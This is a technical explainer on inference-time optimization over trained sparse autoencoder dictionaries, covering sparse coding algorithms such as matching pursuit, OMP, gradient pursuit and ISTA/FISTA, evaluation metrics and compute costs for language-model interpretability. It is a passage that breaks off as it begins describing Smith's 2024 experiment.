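# Inference-time optimization with trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries

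## Dictionary, encoder and sparse code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its decoder holds a long list of directions, called the dictionary. Its encoder computes, in a single pass, which few of these directions to add together, and in what amounts, to reproduce a given piece of activity. Inference-time optimization (ITO) keeps the trained dictionary, discards the encoder, and finds the amounts for each input with a search algorithm. Such searches are older than SAEs and are the usual method in sparse coding, the field SAEs came from. They tend to reconstruct the activity more accurately than the encoder does, but they take longer, and it is not clear that the directions they pick are easier to interpret than the encoder's.

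### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any layer, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers, the activation vector x. A single number in x often does not stand for a single property of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

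One likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents each feature (a property of the input, such as being in Arabic script) as a direction in activation space, and it has more of these directions than coordinates. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but exponentially more fit if small deviations are allowed. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) attributes this result to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.

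Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. If two features have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.3, an input that contains only the first, at strength 1, also measures 0.3 along the second, so the absent feature looks partly present. This superposition noise accumulates when many features are active together, so the arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. This account remains a hypothesis, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable SAE decomposition would be useful even if the network represented some things in another way.

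### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE approximates the activation as

x ≈ x̂ = Dz + b

where D is the dictionary, a matrix with n rows and m columns, and m is usually much larger than n. Each column is an atom, a direction of length one. The code z holds m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The latents with non-zero coefficients form its support, and b is a constant offset. In the experiments of Bricken and colleagues x came from a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

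The encoder computes the code from the activation:

z = σ(Wx + bₑ)

For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of x with one row of W, adds a bias and applies a function σ. In the original design, σ is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Later designs use TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, or JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero. A ReLU encoder computes each latent's value independently of the others. Even if one atom already accounts for all of x, a second latent will also be active unless its own row of W and bias keep its value at zero.

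Training adjusts D, W and the biases together, over a very large number of activations (eight billion for Bricken and colleagues), to minimize

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by λ. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but the count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Designers also fix the length of each atom at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling every atom, without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser.

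### Learning the dictionary, finding the code

An SAE thus learns a dictionary from the whole body of data and finds a code over that dictionary for each activation. O'Neill and colleagues call these two tasks dictionary learning and sparse inference. In 2024 Lewis Smith, in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, argued for treating them separately. The encoder and decoder do logically separate jobs, although it is natural to think of them as mirror images because W and D are both weight matrices between the same two spaces. After training, D is just a list of vectors, and any algorithm that finds sparse combinations of vectors can use it.

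Sparse inference is hard even when the dictionary is known. The m unknowns outnumber the n equations, so infinitely many codes reproduce x exactly, and only requiring few non-zero coefficients can single one out. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Compressed sensing, the theory of such problems, nevertheless shows that a nonlinear algorithm can recover a code with k non-zero coefficients out of m from roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, provided the dictionary keeps sparse codes well apart. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a million concepts with 100 active at once: nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two, so a concept can be present in the activations as a direction even though a linear readout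 can't recover it.

These guarantees apply to well-behaved dictionaries, and SAE training does not ensure that the dictionary is well-behaved. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stresses that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe how inference errors during training distort the signal that updates the dictionary, while a poor dictionary limits what inference can recover. ITO applied to a trained SAE therefore still uses a dictionary shaped by that SAE's encoder.

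### The amortization gap

Classical sparse coding runs a new optimization for every input. An SAE pays once, for training the encoder, and spreads that cost over all later inputs, which is why statisticians speak of amortized inference. The saving comes at the risk of a worse code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define the loss precisely. For a given x and D, let

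Q(z) = ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

where R penalizes dense codes, for instance by their L1 norm. If f(x) is the encoder's code, the amortization gap is

Q(f(x)) − min Q(z)

with the minimum taken over all codes z. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code. O'Neill and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions a one-pass encoder cannot close it for all inputs.

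Both terms of the subtraction use the same dictionary, so the gap does not measure the dictionary's quality. The gap is a difference in the objective Q, and a code with a lower Q may not be closer to the features that the network uses. Experimenters rarely know the true minimum for a large dictionary, so they use the best code that some algorithm finds, which makes their figures lower bounds on the gap.

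*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term in this narrow sense. It compares a trained encoder with a one-shot form of orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks a support and then solves for the best coefficients on it. In one configuration, the two supports overlapped by about 82%, and refitting the coefficients lowered the relative error by 0.024 but reduced throughput by a factor of 2.6.

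Other authors use the term "amortization gap" more loosely. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use it for the difference between SAEs and per-input methods in how accurately they recover the true code, and in some of their comparisons the per-input method has learned its own dictionary. Replacing the encoder may not close this gap, because part of it, the larger part in their experiments, comes from the dictionary atoms. Papers that define the term differently can therefore report very different amortization gaps without contradicting each other.

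### Shrinkage

Some of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose a dictionary has one atom, the activation is exactly that atom at strength 1, and the penalty's coefficient λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 1/2, even though z = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this example to explain shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of coefficients under an L1 penalty. For a true strength g, the same calculation gives g − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, so strong features lose a constant amount and weak ones vanish. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites the equivalent formula g − cd/2, where c is the penalty's coefficient and d the dimension.

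Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty in the objective, so an exact minimizer of the same loss would also shrink its coefficients, even though its amortization gap would be zero. A search that limits the number of active latents without penalizing their size does not shrink them. When such a search beats an L1-trained encoder, the improvement may therefore come partly from choosing better latents and partly from having no penalty.

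*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which proposed TopK SAEs for language models, tests the values the encoder gives latents separately from its choice of which latents to activate. The test holds the decoder and the encoder's set of active latents fixed and re-optimizes only those latents' values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which need no L1 penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that refitting closed 91% of an L1-trained SAE's reconstruction gap, with magnitudes rising by nearly a quarter. If that figure is at all typical, ITO can achieve much of its possible gain on an L1-trained SAE without searching for new latents.

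An encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that only detection needs the sparsity penalty, so their Gated SAE applies it only to that part. They add that rescaling the shrunken coefficients afterwards is not always enough, because the penalty may also have pushed the encoder and decoder directions away from their best positions.

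### The 2023 argument for a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried several stronger algorithms before settling on the one-pass encoder. One reason was that an SAE scales easily to billions of activations. The other was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong". A network's own layers process their input with a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, and do not solve an NP-hard problem at every token. A feature that only an iterative search can extract might therefore be present in the activations without the network using it, and an interpretation built on such features would describe the data, not the model. An SAE encoder has nearly the same form as one of the network's layers, so it should be about as good as the network at extracting features from superposition.

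Bricken and colleagues raised this as a plausible concern but gave no experimental evidence of such phantom features. Smith calls the concern important but thinks it applies much less to ITO than to full sparse coding, because ITO uses a dictionary that an ordinary SAE has already learned. That seems right about the atoms, but the search might still assign a latent to an input on which the network's next layer could not have detected it. One test is to change the latent's coefficient and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. SAE training never uses these downstream effects, so they provide independent evidence.

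### What the measures can show

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. Researchers have since relied on several metrics.

L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients in a code, averaged over inputs. It measures how short the explanations are, but not what the latents mean. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, where an SAE with unlimited atoms could reconstruct every activation perfectly at an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing from it.

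Variance explained is 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖²/σ²(x), where ‖x̂ − x‖² is the squared reconstruction error and σ²(x) is the variance of the activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The metric treats every direction alike, whether or not the model depends on it. A high value also does not prove that the atoms match the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports synthetic experiments with 256 known features in which reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand training updates, while the atoms aligned with the true directions only slowly and incompletely.

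Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. The score is (L₀ − L_SAE)/(L₀ − L), where L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss with a vector of zeros. The score weights errors by their effect on the model, but replacing x with zeros harms predictions so much that scores tend to be close to 100%. When Google DeepMind's team inserted an SAE into GPT-2 XL, the loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. Using zeros instead raised it above 10, so the SAE still scored around 97.5%.

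Plotting either fidelity measure against L0 gives the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, which researchers have used to compare most new designs. Karvonen and colleagues regard it as "necessary but not sufficient". In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on this kind of measure but much better at separating independent concepts.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) directly measures how well the learned features recover the true ones. It pairs learned features with true ones to maximize their agreement, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. The pairing is necessary because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the order of a dictionary's columns is arbitrary. MCC can be applied to atoms to evaluate the dictionary or to coefficients to evaluate the codes, a distinction that matters whenever only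 the encoder changes. Computing it requires knowing the true features, so it can only be used on synthetic data.

Sparse probing is a partial substitute on real models. For a labelled concept such as positive sentiment, Karvonen and colleagues select the k latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then train a linear classifier on only those latents. High accuracy at k = 1 means one latent tracks the concept on these data. The test covers only labelled concepts, and it does not show that the model uses the latent.

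Such averages can hide a failure called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent that is active on most tokens beginning with "S" but silent on "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. The specific latent's atom pointed about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's, but it was about five times as active as the general latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the experimenters removed this component, the specific latent lost its effect on the model's spelling of the word.

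They reproduced absorption with four artificial, mutually orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, its latent absorbed the more general feature's direction, and the general latent did not fire when both were present. Because the features were orthogonal, superposition noise cannot be the cause. The sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two, so training favors absorption. Better optimization of the same objective therefore does not favor undoing absorption that is already in the dictionary. Absorption scores come mostly from first-letter tasks, where the right answer is known for every token, and it is uncertain how well they generalize to other hierarchies of concepts.

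Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model in place of a human reader. The model is given passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge then uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages will activate the latent, and the score is the judge's accuracy. The score measures how well a short description predicts a latent's activation, but not how the latent affects the output of the model the SAE was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues report that the score often does not clearly distinguish SAE architectures, so equal scores are weak evidence that two encoders are equally interpretable.

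## How sparse codes are computed over a fixed dictionary, and at what cost

Measuring or closing an amortization gap requires an algorithm that finds sparse codes without the encoder. Signal-processing researchers published the usual ones between 1993 and 2009. These algorithms can select the wrong atoms even when they reconstruct an activation perfectly, and in their basic form some take more compute per token than running the language model itself.

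### Choosing the support

Sparse inference looks for the code z that minimizes ‖x − Dz‖² using at most k atoms, meaning that z has at most k non-zero coefficients. From here on, x is the activation minus the offset b. *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad, 2008) also describes a version of the problem that looks for the fewest atoms that keep the error within a fixed tolerance.

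When the support is known, finding the best coefficients is an ordinary least-squares problem. Choosing the support makes the problem NP-hard, and a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 10²⁵⁵ possible supports of 85 atoms. In *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) therefore settle for a suboptimal expansion computed by a greedy algorithm, which builds the support one atom at a time. The main alternative replaces the count of atoms with the L1 penalty, which makes the problem convex, so small downhill steps lead to the minimum.

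A dictionary of three atoms in two dimensions is enough to show how the methods differ:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6)

Suppose features d₁ and d₂ are present at strengths 1 and 0.5, and d₃ is absent. Then x = (1, 0.5), and its inner products with the three atoms are 1, 0.5 and 1.1. The absent atom has the highest score because it overlaps with both d₁ and d₂.

A one-pass encoder that scored atoms by these inner products and kept the top two would return 1.1 d₃ + 1 d₁ = (1.88, 0.66). The squared error is 0.8, compared with a squared length of 1.25 for x. The error is large because the encoder counts the first axis twice: 1.1 d₃ already contributes 0.88 along it. A trained encoder has its own weights and biases and might encode this input correctly, but it would have to do so without making its codes for other inputs worse. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse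 Autoencoders*, point out that theory guarantees one-pass recovery only if the dictionary's mutual coherence is small. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms, and here it is 0.8.

### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced the simplest greedy method. It keeps a residual r, the part of x that the code does not yet explain. At the start r = x and z = 0, and each step does the following:

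1. Compute the inner products g = Dᵀr.
2. Pick the atom j with the largest |gⱼ|.
3. Add gⱼ to the coefficient zⱼ.
4. Subtract gⱼdⱼ from r.

Since dⱼ has length one, gⱼ is the amount of dⱼ that lowers the error most. The new residual is at right angles to dⱼ, so by Pythagoras the squared error falls by gⱼ².

The classical algorithm allows negative coefficients, but SAE latents are normally zero or positive. Dropping the absolute value in the second step and stopping when no inner product is positive keeps the coefficients nonnegative. Costa and colleagues, who build matching pursuit into an SAE, also select the largest signed inner product.

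In the example, the first step takes d₃ with coefficient 1.1. The squared error drops from 1.25 to 0.04, and the residual is (0.12, −0.16), whose inner products with the atoms are 0.12, −0.16 and 0. Non-negative matching pursuit then takes d₁ with coefficient 0.12, which leaves a residual of (0, −0.16). No atom has a positive inner product with this residual, so the search ends. The resulting code, 1.1 d₃ + 0.12 d₁, contains too much d₃, and the algorithm cannot reduce that coefficient. With signs allowed, matching pursuit would instead follow the first step by subtracting 0.16 d₂ and then adding 0.12 d₁. This reproduces x exactly, but it uses all three atoms and gives d₂ a negative coefficient even though its feature is present.

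Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, illustrate this weakness of matching pursuit with two non-orthogonal atoms in a plane. Subtracting one atom's contribution disturbs the fit along the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. The error tends to zero but never reaches it in a finite number of steps, even though the right amounts of the two atoms would reproduce the vector exactly.

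### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The remedy that Pati and colleagues propose is to recompute all the coefficients whenever an atom joins the support. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms by the same rule as matching pursuit. It then solves the least-squares problem on the whole support S,

z_S = (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ x

where D_S contains only the columns of D in S. The residual x − D_S z_S is then at right angles to every atom chosen so far, so the algorithm never picks an atom twice, and it finishes in at most as many steps as the dictionary has atoms. Pati and colleagues are careful about what is optimal here. The coefficients are the best possible for the atoms selected, but another selection of the same size may fit better.

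For non-negative codes, the least-squares fit needs a constraint as well, because an unconstrained fit can push an earlier coefficient below zero. In the three-atom example the constraint happens not to matter. Non-negative OMP takes d₃ and then d₁, as matching pursuit did, and solving for both together gives

x = 0.833 d₃ + 0.333 d₁

The two-atom code has zero error, but it includes d₃, which is not part of the true code, and omits d₂, which is. Ordinary OMP, which compares absolute values, selects d₂ second and gives 1.25 d₃ − 0.25 d₂, which also fits x exactly with the wrong support. Refitting removes all of matching pursuit's error here but does not bring the support any closer to the true one.

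OMP needs fewer steps than matching pursuit but does more computation in each. Pati and colleagues compared the total computation on two signals, using a dictionary of 351 wavelets. For the first signal, OMP needed three to eight times as much computation as matching pursuit to reach the same accuracy. The second signal was a combination of exactly three atoms, which OMP found in three steps, while matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. They conjectured, without proof, that OMP would need less computation than matching pursuit for very redundant dictionaries.

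### Gradient pursuit

Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, tried to get close to OMP's accuracy without solving the least-squares problem exactly. Their gradient pursuit picks an atom as before, adds it to S, and then moves all the coefficients in S one step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. That direction is g_S, the inner products g restricted to S, which the algorithm has already computed to choose the atom.

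How far to move also has an exact answer. Let c = D_S g_S be the change in the reconstruction for a step of size one. After a step of size a, the squared error is

‖r − ac‖² = ‖r‖² − 2a⟨r, c⟩ + a²‖c‖²

This is a parabola in a, with its lowest point at

a = ⟨r, c⟩ / ‖c‖²

The update is therefore z_S ← z_S + a g_S and r ← r − ac.

One such step generally does not reach the least-squares solution, so atoms already in S can still overlap with the residual. Blumensath and Davies let the algorithm select those atoms again, which amounts to taking another gradient step on the same support. When they instead required it to select a new atom at every step, it recovered the true support less often.

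Lewis Smith, who used gradient pursuit for Google DeepMind's ITO experiments in 2024, made two changes to keep the coefficients non-negative. His version selects the largest signed inner product instead of ignoring signs, and it resets to zero any coefficient that the update makes negative. Because this clipping changes the code after the step size a has been computed, a is no longer exactly optimal, and the shortcut r ← r − ac no longer gives the right residual. Smith's implementation therefore recomputes the residual from the coefficients at the start of every step.

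On the three-atom example, the first two steps of non-negative gradient pursuit give the same code as matching pursuit, 1.1 d₃ + 0.12 d₁, because the residual after the first step is orthogonal to d₃ and the gradient does not change d₃'s coefficient. At the third step, the residual (0, −0.16) has an inner product of −0.096 with d₃, so gradient pursuit lowers d₃'s coefficient from 1.1 to 1.004, which matching pursuit could not do. The fourth step raises d₁'s coefficient to 0.197. After the first step, the error shrinks by a fifth at every step, from 0.2 to 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102, and the code approaches OMP's 0.833 d₃ + 0.333 d₁.

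Gradient pursuit did much better than that in Blumensath and Davies's tests, which used random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions. For signals made of 12 atoms, OMP reduced the error to nearly zero in 12 steps, gradient pursuit took slightly more, and matching pursuit took nearly 100. Matching pursuit found the exact support in 90% of cases only when fewer than 20 atoms were active. A refined version of gradient pursuit, which also uses the previous step's direction, did so with up to 28. These margins may not hold for SAEs, which may learn groups of very similar atoms, whereas random atoms are spread out evenly.

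### Shrinking instead of selecting: ISTA and FISTA

Greedy methods commit to one atom at a time. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes the same L1-penalized loss as the original SAEs, with penalty weight λ, but holds D fixed and adjusts all m coefficients at every step. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, derived it by adding a threshold to an older gradient method for inverse problems and proved that it converges. In the form that Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, give, with step size η, the update is

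z ← T(z + 2ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

The expression in brackets is an ordinary gradient step on the squared error. The function T then moves every coefficient towards zero by λη and sets those smaller than λη to zero:

T(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − λη, 0)

The simpler non-negative version, T(v) = max(v − λη, 0), is a ReLU with a negative bias. Starting from z = 0, ISTA's first step gives max(2ηDᵀx − λη, 0), which is a ReLU encoder with W = 2ηDᵀ and every bias equal to −λη. An SAE's encoder can therefore do what one step of ISTA does, but training can choose better weights than 2ηDᵀ. A one-pass encoder lacks the feedback in ISTA's later steps, which use the reconstruction so far, Dz, and so let active latents suppress others that explain the same part of x.

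The step size η must not be too large. Beck and Teboulle use η = 1/L, where L is twice the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and they find a workable L by trial when that eigenvalue is unknown. For unit-length atoms, the largest eigenvalue is at least m/n, the number of atoms divided by the dimension. For 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, it is at least 14, so η is at most about 0.035. A wider dictionary therefore tends to require shorter steps.

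In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 2 and η is 1/4. With λ = 0.1, the first step gives coefficients of 0.475, 0.225 and 0.525, so all three atoms are active. The coefficient of d₂ then shrinks to zero after about 48 steps, even though d₂ is in the true code. The algorithm converges to 0.806 d₃ + 0.306 d₁, a slightly shrunken version of OMP's wrong answer. The L1 penalty is lower for that answer because OMP's coefficients, 0.833 and 0.333, sum to 1.167, while those of the true code, 1 and 0.5, sum to 1.5. Even a perfect optimizer of the SAE's own objective therefore returns the wrong features in this example.

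ISTA's slowness is general. Beck and Teboulle prove that after k steps the objective exceeds its minimum by at most L‖z₀ − z*‖²/(2k), where z₀ is the starting code and z* an optimal one. Their faster version, FISTA, takes the same shrinkage step from a different point. It extrapolates along the direction of the latest change:

zₖ = ISTA step from yₖ

yₖ₊₁ = zₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(zₖ − zₖ₋₁)

with y₁ = z₀, t₁ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. The factor in front of the last bracket starts at zero and approaches one, so the momentum builds up. The extra work is negligible, and the bound improves to 2L‖z₀ − z*‖²/(k + 1)². After 100 steps this is about 25 times smaller than the bound for ISTA. On a blurred photograph, Beck and Teboulle found that FISTA had reached a lower objective after 100 iterations than ISTA had after 1,000. In the three-atom example, FISTA removes d₂ after 17 steps instead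 of 48, and so arrives at the same wrong code sooner.

With either algorithm, the user sets λ rather than the number of atoms, and the resulting L0 varies between activations. The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients, which one can correct by refitting them with least squares on the support the algorithm found. Greedy methods are more convenient for comparisons at a fixed L0, since one can stop them after k atoms.

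### When a sparse code is unique

No algorithm could have reliably identified the true features in the example, because the dictionary allows three different two-atom codes that reproduce x exactly: d₁ + 0.5 d₂, 0.833 d₃ + 0.333 d₁, and 1.25 d₃ − 0.25 d₂. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out only the last. If the features had really been d₃ at 0.833 and d₁ at 0.333, the activation would still have been (1, 0.5), and OMP's answer would have been right.

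A dictionary rules out such ties for codes of up to k atoms if its spark is greater than 2k. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. If two different codes of up to k atoms gave the same x, their difference would be a nonzero code that uses at most 2k atoms and sums to zero. Those atoms would be linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is above 2k. In the example, any two atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3, which guarantees that one-atom codes are unique but does not guarantee it for two-atom codes.

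The spark of a large dictionary is typically intractable to compute, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, but the coherence μ gives a lower bound. If a linear combination of p atoms sums to zero, the other p − 1 atoms must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. This bound is easy to compute but very pessimistic. A single pair of atoms with a dot product of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to codes with one atom. Even an ideally spread dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.02, which limits the guarantee to codes with at most 25 atoms.

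Spark also deals only with exact ties. Real activations contain noise and features that the dictionary lacks, so two codes that give nearly the same x are almost as troublesome. The restricted isometry property covers this case. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s atoms. At order 2k with δ below 1, two different k-atom codes always give different activations, and the smaller δ is, the further apart these are. Random Gaussian dictionaries have the property with high probability once the dimension exceeds a constant times k ln(m/k). For 85 active atoms out of 32,768 that expression comes to about 500, well below 2,304, so a random dictionary of this shape might well be good enough, depending on the constant. A learned one may contain many near-duplicates.

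Even when the sparse code is unique, a given algorithm may not find it. Blumensath and Davies cite a sufficient condition for greedy methods, which concerns how well atoms in the true support S can approximate each atom outside it. If the coefficients of each best approximation have absolute values that sum to at most 1, matching pursuit and its relatives pick only atoms from S. In the example, d₃ = 0.8 d₁ + 0.6 d₂, so the sum is 1.4 and the condition fails. An atom that lies between two true features can correlate more strongly with the residual than either of them, which is why the search picked d₃ at the first step.

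Costa and colleagues cite a result showing that matching pursuit still recovers the active components of a highly coherent dictionary if the correlations stay within small groups of atoms. Whether an SAE's dictionary meets this condition has to be tested empirically.

### Operation counts

Most of the computation in each greedy step is the product g = Dᵀr, which takes the inner product of the residual with each atom. An encoder does a multiplication of the same size to compute Wx, so one step of matching pursuit takes about as much compute as one full encoder pass.

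Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has activations of 2,304 dimensions, and an SAE for it might have 32,768 latents. The counts below are calculated from these sizes, not measured. One encoder pass takes 2,304 × 32,768, or about 75 million, multiply-adds. Matching pursuit with 85 steps takes 85 times as many, or 6.4 billion per token. Gemma-2-2B has roughly 2.6 billion parameters and uses each about once per token, so a forward pass takes roughly 2.6 billion multiply-adds per token, excluding the comparisons between tokens in its attention layers. Encoding one layer's activations by plain matching pursuit would therefore take about two and a half times as much arithmetic as running the whole model. With a dictionary of 524,288 atoms, it would take about 100 billion multiply-adds per token, equivalent to about 40 forward passes.

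OMP's least-squares solutions for all 85 steps together add less than 1% to this computation, by the operation counts of Rubinstein and colleagues, because they involve only the selected atoms. Blumensath and Davies avoided OMP because of its memory use. It has to store a factorization of the selected atoms, which was infeasible for their audio example, two and a half seconds of jazz with 110,592 samples. At 2,304 dimensions and 85 atoms, the same storage takes less than a megabyte per token in 32-bit floats.

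For SAEs, the stronger objection to the usual exact solvers concerns hardware. Smith points out that they run step by step and access memory in patterns that suit GPUs and TPUs badly, and that moving every activation to the CPU would be awkward in the middle of a forward pass. Gradient pursuit needs only matrix multiplications. The standard count is two multiplications with the full dictionary per step, one for g and one for c, which comes to 12.8 billion multiply-adds over 85 steps. Smith's version uses three per step because it also recomputes the residual with the full dictionary. Only the selected atoms contribute to c and the residual, so a sparse implementation could avoid most of the work of computing them, but Smith judged dense multiplication to be a better fit for accelerators.

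ISTA and FISTA also multiply once by D and once by Dᵀ in each iteration. The amount of computation depends on the number of iterations and not directly on L0. With dense arithmetic, a hundred iterations would take about 15 billion multiply-adds.

### The Gram-matrix shortcut

Most of the arithmetic in matching pursuit repeats earlier work. When the algorithm subtracts gⱼdⱼ from the residual, each atom's inner product changes by a predictable amount:

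gᵢ ← gᵢ − gⱼ⟨dⱼ, dᵢ⟩

The products ⟨dⱼ, dᵢ⟩ depend only on the dictionary, so one can compute them all in advance and store them as the m × m Gram matrix G = DᵀD. Each step then finds the largest entry of g and subtracts a multiple of the corresponding column of G from g. In the three-atom example, the column for d₃ is (0.8, 0.6, 1). Subtracting 1.1 times this column from (1, 0.5, 1.1) gives (0.12, −0.16, 0), the inner products for the second step, without using the residual.

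With 32,768 atoms, such a step takes 32,768 multiply-adds instead of 75 million. The first set of inner products still takes the full 75 million, but the next 85 steps add only about 4%, so matching pursuit requires hardly more arithmetic than the encoder.

Rubinstein and colleagues worked out the corresponding method for OMP and called it Batch-OMP. OMP changes all its coefficients at every step, so one column is not enough. The update is

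g = Dᵀx − G_S z_S

where G_S holds the columns of G for the atoms in S, and step i has to combine i columns. They also derived a formula for the squared error that does without the residual, so that the algorithm can stop at a target error as well as at a target number of atoms. Gradient pursuit needs the same kind of combination. For 85 atoms out of 32,768 in 2,304 dimensions, the approximate multiply-adds per token are, again by arithmetic:

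| Method | Full product Dᵀr at each step | Stored Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 6.4 billion | 78 million |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 6.4 billion | 200 million |
| Gradient pursuit, dense | 12.8 billion | 200 million |

Computing G takes about 1.2 trillion multiply-adds, and using it saves matching pursuit that many after about 200 tokens. Rubinstein and colleagues found the same pattern on a much smaller problem, with 512 atoms in 256 dimensions and 8 atoms per code. Batch-OMP needed about 30 times as many operations as standard OMP for a single signal, fewer than half as many for 100 signals, and about a seventh as many for 100,000. ITO can keep reusing G because its dictionary never changes, whereas during training every update to the dictionary makes G out of date.

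Memory is the limit because the size of G grows with the square of the number of atoms. For 32,768 atoms, G takes 4.3 GB in 32-bit floats, which is about 14 times as much as the dictionary but still fits on an ordinary data-center GPU. For 524,288 atoms, it takes about 1.1 TB, more than any single GPU holds. Computing columns only when the search needs them does not help, because each new column takes as much computation as the full multiplication it replaces.

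Operation counts also understate search time. An encoder performs one large multiplication that a GPU can spread over thousands of processing units, whereas each of the search's 85 steps must wait for the previous one. Processing many tokens at once keeps the GPU busy, but with a Gram matrix each token needs its own 85 columns, so the GPU must read about 11 MB per token at this width. Speed may then depend more on memory traffic than on arithmetic.

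## 2024: replacing the encoder of a trained autoencoder

In April 2024, Lewis Smith took several trained SAEs, discarded their encoders and computed the codes by gradient pursuit instead. The experiment appeared in Google DeepMind's progress update, a collection of short pieces that had not met its interpretability team's bar for a paper. Google DeepMind expected some of them to be wrong. Gradient pursuit reconstructed activations better than the encoders did, but partly because SAEs at the time had weaknesses that newer designs have reduced.

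### Smith's experiment

Smith's main aim was to compare dictionaries. One SAE can outperform another because it has better atoms or a better encoder, and the usual tests do not separate the two. Running the same search over both dictionaries separates them by taking the encoders out of the comparison. Some applications need only the atoms anyway. In activation steering, for example, researchers change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations.

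The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the neuron activations of a one-layer language model. They differed in the weight of the L1 penalty, so some encoders used many more latents per token than others. For each dictionary, Smith ran gradient pursuit at a range of target L0 values, replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, and measured loss recovered.

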